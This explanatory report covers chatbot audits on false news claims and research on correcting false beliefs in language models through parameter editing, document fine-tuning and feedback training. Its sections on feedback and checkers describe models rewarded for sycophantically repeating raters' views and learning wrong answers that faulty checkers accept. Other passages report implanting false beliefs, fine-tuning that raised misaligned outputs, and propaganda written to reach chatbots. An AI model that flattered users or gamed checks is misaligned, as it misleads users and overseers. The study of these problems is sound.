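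NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the claims an average of 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The technology site The Decoder reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero over that year, as chatbots gained live web search. The remaining answers were accurate, so the share of accurate answers rose from 51% to 65%.

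| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Gave an accurate answer | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of all answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots therefore gave both more false answers and more accurate ones. NewsGuard's broader measure of failure, which includes refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling. Some of that rise could come from harder questions that the chatbots had previously declined to answer.

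Refusals can't explain everything, because Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, had debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. Mistral's rate stayed at 36.67%. Rates in 2025 ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's Pi. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 30, which suggests that each chatbot answered 30 questions. If so, only two answers separate Claude from Google's Gemini, the next best at 16.67%.

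A year later, NewsGuard worked with the US public broadcaster NPR on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

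NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. It counted a chatbot's answer as a failure if the answer did not challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results as one if its relevant links offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, though Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

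#### Why the figures are not a trend

The figures of 35% false in 2025 and three-quarters debunked in 2026 don't establish an improvement, because the first audit covered false claims in the news generally and the second covered state propaganda. The questions and the products tested also changed. The 2026 result doesn't mean that chatbots repeated a quarter of the stories, since an answer can fail to debunk a story without repeating it. With 30 questions, a few unusually easy or hard ones could also move the result by several points.

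In other audits, the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) describes a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in which 45% of more than 3,000 answers had a significant problem. Poor sourcing affected 31% of answers, and 20% had a factual inaccuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

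NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells its reliability data to improve AI models, among other uses, and benefits if developers think their chatbots can't judge sources. This doesn't make its figures wrong, and independent evidence suggests that some chatbots used to refuse more often. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini often declined questions about the 2024 British election. But NewsGuard chooses which false claims to test, and a different selection could give a different rate. In the 2026 test, NPR analysed the answers itself, using fact-checks that NewsGuard supplied.

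Google disputed NPR's method, arguing that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. That is a fair objection to treating the rate as the error rate of ordinary searches. It matters less for comparing chatbots with search engines, since both received the same questions, although the two definitions of failure differ slightly.

### Propaganda or missing coverage?

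NewsGuard says chatbots repeat false stories because propagandists deliberately write for them, though the audits do not show why it happens. NewsGuard's main example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, six of the ten chatbots repeated a story from the network that the Moldovan parliamentary leader Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

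The source experiments suggest why this could work. Models are more likely to believe a claim that appears on many sites, and they may also trust a site with a newspaper-like name as they would a newspaper. NewsGuard found that chatbots confused long-established newspapers with Russian sites that had similar names.

Another possible explanation is that nobody has published accurate coverage. Reporters have little reason to write that a politician did not say something, so a search for a newly invented quotation may find almost nothing but false pages. Even a careful reader of those results would then see no contradiction. This resembles the case of a training set with 250 false documents and no true ones on the same question, except that the gap in search results may last only until somebody publishes a correction.

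Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own articles about them. Several models gave misinformation before publication, when there were fewer reliable sources to find. Models also gave misinformation afterwards, so missing coverage cannot be the only cause unless the search failed to find the new article. The search may instead have found it, but the models believed many copies of the claim over a single correction, just as models in the experiment chose two identical tables over one government table.

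NPR's results fit the coverage explanation somewhat better than the idea that models are especially easy targets for propaganda. Russia's shelling of a world heritage site was a prominent event, and every chatbot rejected the false version despite Kremlin-aligned efforts to spread it. AI answers also cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them. If propagandists had found a way to reach models in particular, the models would probably have cited these sites more often than search engines linked to them.

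Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also finds that access to carefully chosen evidence improves performance more than capability does. Models that relied on their built-in knowledge scored about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 at labelling claims, and advanced reasoning added only 0.06.

The two explanations are compatible, because flooding the web with a claim is most effective where nobody else has written about it. A government can also create such a gap by controlling its country's press, even if it isn't trying to influence AI systems. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Searching across languages can sometimes help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR of cases in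 which a chatbot found the only article debunking a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

Separating the two causes would require an experiment that varied the number of false pages and the number of reliable ones independently. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Blocking known propaganda sites addresses only the supply of false pages, and may not work for long. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites in March 2025, but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. Where reliable coverage is missing, a chatbot would do better to trace a claim to its origin or report that it found no independent confirmation. ChatGPT did something like this in NPR's test when it noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

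### Pages that used to be right

Chatbots can also give wrong answers when plenty of reliable text is available. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive political questions, such as those on asylum. More often, they gave outdated information as if it were current.

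*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, published by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that on 15 September 2026 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly support payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Nobody planted these errors, and the correct answers were easy to find. But years of pages that were accurate when published named Starmer as prime minister, and a model that relies on the number of pages or their publishers' reputations will favour them over a few recent ones unless it also considers the dates.

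## Can a false belief be corrected after training?

A developer whose chatbot still names the previous prime minister can put the correct name in the prompt, but the model may abandon it when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, even a model trained to accept facts stated in its prompt abandoned them under push-back more readily than models trained on documents about each fact.

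A more lasting correction has to change the model's parameters. Developers can edit the parameters that seem to store the fact, train the model on documents that state the right version, or reward answers that people approve or that pass automatic checks. They can also ask the model to review its own answer, which does not change the parameters.

A corrected model should be able to use a new fact as well as repeat it. If a country moves its capital, the model should name the new city however a user words the question. It should also predict that the embassies will move there, but its answer about the country's highest mountain should not change.

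### Editing the parameters that store a fact

Most current editing methods look for the word and the layer at which a change in the model's internal activity has the most effect on the answer. The word is usually the last one in the subject's name. One standard test case changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Let k be the activity that enters a layer's weight matrix W when the model reads "Darrieux", and let m be the output that would make it answer "English". The method needs a change Δ for which (W + Δ)k = m. The smallest one is

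Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

If another name produces the activity k′, the edit shifts the output for that name by

Δk′ = (m − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k).

The change doesn't affect a name for which k · k′ is zero. A name whose k′ has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it gets 80% of the change, whether or not it should. Practical methods therefore also penalise changes to a sample of other facts, but no sample can cover everything the model knows.

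Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how well editing corrects real mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and applied six editing methods to the ones that a model had answered wrongly. On average, the edited Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 38.5% of the time, although earlier tests had reported success rates of about 96%. Those tests supplied parts of the right answer and cut off the model's output at the length of that answer. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", the testing program supplied "Horacio" before the model predicted the next word, whatever the model had written. Without this help, two of the newer methods scored only 1.2% and 21.6%, mainly because the edited models wrote something false after the right answer.

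Rewording the question lowered some scores further. With ROME, a well-known editing method, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 41.1%. With a restricted form of ordinary fine-tuning, it fell less, from 61.1% to 56.0%. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, the average success rate dropped to about 10%. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also reports that older methods collapsed on two Llama models after many edits. They still worked on Qwen3-8B, but ROME made the model's answers to unrelated questions much worse.

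#### Does an edit reach its consequences?

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives an example of an edit that changes who the musician Prince's sibling is. The table pairs questions from that example with results from *SUIT* (2025), which measured accuracy on the same kinds of questions after 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT are editing methods.

| Question | Should the answer change? | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
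|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Yes | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

No method correctly answered any question that described the subject of an edit without naming it, such as one that referred to Prince only as the founder of Paisley Park Records. This may be a limit of the approach, because the edit takes effect when the model reads Prince's name. An edit to a country's capital could similarly fail to affect a question about where its ambassadors work.

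*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also disrupted 64.7% of the related facts that should have stayed the same. Disruption was more common when the edited fact and the related fact produced similar internal activity, as the formula predicts. The 64.7% covers only facts close to the edited one, not everything the model knows. The rates vary a lot between tests. AlphaEdit disrupted 71.2% of such facts here, while its 59.7% accuracy on questions like the one about Prince's mother implies a disruption rate of at most about 40% in that test.

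#### A shortcut from the name to the answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that many edits create a shortcut. They applied nine methods to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tested the edited facts with "not" added, as in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one dataset, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the same statements correctly when asked whether they were true.

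Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapsed on all four of their collections, but their figures include an exception. On one collection, the same edited Llama model gave the new answer to 77.5% of ordinary questions and only 6.2% of negated ones. Unedited language models can also mishandle "not", so the edits may not cause the whole problem. The true-or-false result is harder to attribute to this weakness, because a model that believed the new fact should recognise it as true.

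### Training on documents that state the correction

Fine-tuning on documents works like pretraining, so the model meets the new fact in many settings instead of in a single sentence.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit on their 24 false claims. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Without mentioning the claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a commercial bakery and estimate its maintenance budget. Models trained on documents usually gave answers that fitted the false claims, except the most absurd ones. AlphaEdit often taught the model only one aspect of a claim. AlphaEdit replaces short facts, so the researchers had to cut detailed stories into single sentences for it, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each sentence didn't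 help.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. A model that has only read restatements of "The capital is now X" may therefore do worse on the embassy question than one that has also read travel advice and diplomatic news.

Document training has side effects too. Some models brought up the new claim where it didn't belong, such as mentioning a particular drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each training document with a special tag reduced this problem. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning did better than specialised editing on facts written as free text, and that its advantage grew with the number of facts changed at once.

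Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods, so their results apply to corrections only by analogy. A true correction should be easier to teach because it fits the rest of the model's knowledge. But a common misconception may be supported by far more pretraining text than most of the facts that Slocum and colleagues overwrote.

### What a model holds after learning two versions

Teaching a model the correct version of a fact doesn't necessarily remove the wrong one. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half the people had two biographies that differed on one point, such as the university they attended. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

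The models with both versions gave the second version for about half the people. The researchers read off a provisional prediction at each layer to trace how the answers formed. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the comparison copy's predictions became even more certain, while those of the copy with contradictory biographies became less certain as rival answers gained probability. The conflict also appeared in the last few layers of the other three models.

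When a model had given one version, the researchers then amplified the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the other. (Attention heads are components that carry information from one word to another.) This switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, which shows that the version the model hadn't given was still there. With facts about real subjects, the same method switched 48% to 78% of answers.

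Pham and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that separate pathways retrieve the true and false versions and that the prompt determines which one the model gives. If so, a correction may suppress the false version only on the questions a developer happens to test, and an unusual wording could bring it back. But their models learned both versions together and in equal amounts, whereas a correction comes later and a developer can repeat it thousands of times. After Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents containing new claims, ordinary probes classified most of those claims as true and the original facts as false, so later training can do more than add a second version alongside the first. However, a stricter probe could distinguish most of the implanted claims from real knowledge.

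### Training a model to say what it does not believe

A model can also learn to state a new answer while keeping its old belief. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied how this affects the rest of its behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels, from small errors to nonsense such as the Eiffel Tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

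They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to the training and counted misaligned answers, roughly those expressing harmful or deceptive aims. Models trained on mathematics gave such answers 4% of the time at the mildest level of wrongness and over 60% at the most extreme. General knowledge and other abilities suffered little. The trained models wrote wrong answers to new questions in the same subject, but in multiple-choice tests they still gave the true answer a higher probability.

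A second experiment is closer to a real update, because it changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 facts that the model already believed, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, the researchers produced three sets of answers to the same kinds of question:

- a control set that gave the true outcome;
- an "instructed" set, written by a model under orders to answer from a false claim and never admit that it was false;
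- an "immersive" set, written by a model that had read a coherent account of a world in which the false claim was true.

They removed the orders and the accounts before training, so the new model saw only questions and answers. Models trained on the true outcome gave no more misaligned answers than the original model. Models trained on the instructed sets were more misaligned where a probe showed that the true fact still outweighed the false one. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, although the Pluto fact didn't fit the pattern. The immersive sets caused less misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts, even though they contained the same false claims.

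Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the conflict between statement and belief causes the misalignment, but their evidence is correlational. The most disbelieved answers in the first experiment were also the most bizarre, and a model might learn from them to play a careless or dishonest character. The instructed and immersive answers also differed enough in wording that a simple word-counting program could tell them apart 89% of the time.

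The result matters for corrections because the true answer contradicts what a model believes when it has learned a falsehood. A developer who trains the model to recite the true answer, without giving it any reason to believe that answer, might create the same conflict. The experiment didn't test this, because every new claim in it was false. The true controls agreed with what the model already believed, so they can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of agreement. Checking the training text for harm would give little warning, since two automatic filters flagged at most 2.3% of the answers in any of the false sets.

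### When people do the correcting

Raters usually compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward score r to these choices, often with the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 70% of raters share a misconception and prefer the answer that repeats it, the false answer will score ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the true one. Reinforcement learning favours the answer with the higher score, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^(0.85/β). With β = 0.2, the factor is about 69, so a model that gave the false answer 30% of the time before training will give it 97% of the time afterwards.

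If 70% of raters know the truth instead, the false answer's share falls from 30% to 0.6% by the same calculation. Feedback can therefore remove a mistake that most raters recognise, but it reinforces one that most of them share. This may partly explain why chat models score higher than base models on TruthfulQA, since an informed rater could recognise most of the myths it covers.

Sycophancy is a further problem, because agreeing with the user can win more approval than telling the truth, even when most raters are right. Suppose 80% of raters hold the correct view of some question, 20% hold a false one, and each approves of answers that match their own view. A model that always tells the truth wins approval 80% of the time, while one that works out what each rater thinks and repeats it wins approval every time. A more capable model should be better at working out what raters think, and adding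 more raters with the same mix of views wouldn't help.

Raters who can't judge the facts may judge the style instead. If they prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, they will reward confident mistakes, much as tests do when they give no credit for "I don't know". They may also approve of a polished explanation with a wrong conclusion. Giving raters accurate reference material and time to check answers against it would help.

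### When a program can check the answer

In arithmetic, the checker's result doesn't depend on what anybody believes. If most people thought that 42 + 14 was 54, a calculator would still give 56. For code, a program can run a set of tests on the model's work. But as the experiments with faulty checkers showed, a model can learn to give wrong answers that a checker consistently accepts.

The model also has to produce the right answer before the checker can reward it. If it is right on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%, and training can build on that success. The chance falls to 0.6% if the model is right on one attempt in 10,000. A very firmly held error could therefore survive training even with a perfect checker, because the model almost never tries anything else.

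For most facts about the world, a program can check the model's answer only by comparing it with a database. If the database took a minor composer's birth year from the same faulty encyclopaedia the model learned it from, the check would reward the model for repeating the error.

### Asking the model to check itself

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models could find the false beliefs that document training had given them. They told Llama 3.3 70B that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the false claims only slightly. When they asked it to find errors in a text based on one of these claims, it usually missed the false claim unless it was among the least plausible. They had a second model argue against each claim over four turns. The trained model mostly kept its position and sometimes tried to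 persuade the second model.

Longer reasoning did little to correct the false beliefs. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six false claims and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the model noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. Its reasoning was short by current standards, and it had no search engine or other source of new evidence.

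Self-review worked better when a claim contradicted many other things the model knew. One model used the false inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The baking temperature is connected to fewer other facts, so the model had less to check it against.

Beliefs instilled by a prompt or by AlphaEdit were much easier to overturn under the same pressure. A true correction made either way might be just as fragile, and a model could reason its way back to the original error.

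### Are larger models harder to correct?

Larger models so far do not seem to resist false claims in training documents better than smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models adopted the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. When the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on invented conversations, the largest model also adopted the claims most strongly. They suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data, which would help a developer correct a false belief as much as it would help someone implant one.

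There is much less evidence about the other methods. Yang, Huang and Liu, each with their own colleagues, tested editing mainly on models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, so their results reveal little about the effect of size. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found their pattern in models with 7, 27 and 31 billion parameters, but these models also differed in generation and family. With ratings, larger models could be easier or harder to correct. In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger students at first copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, but they learned more of them as training went on.

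None of these studies corrected a real misconception in models that differ only in size. To do so, researchers could choose myths that every model in a family repeats, train each model on the same corrective documents, and then ask it about what follows from the correction. They would also need to try wordings that favour the myth, because a larger model might learn the correction faster and still keep the myth.
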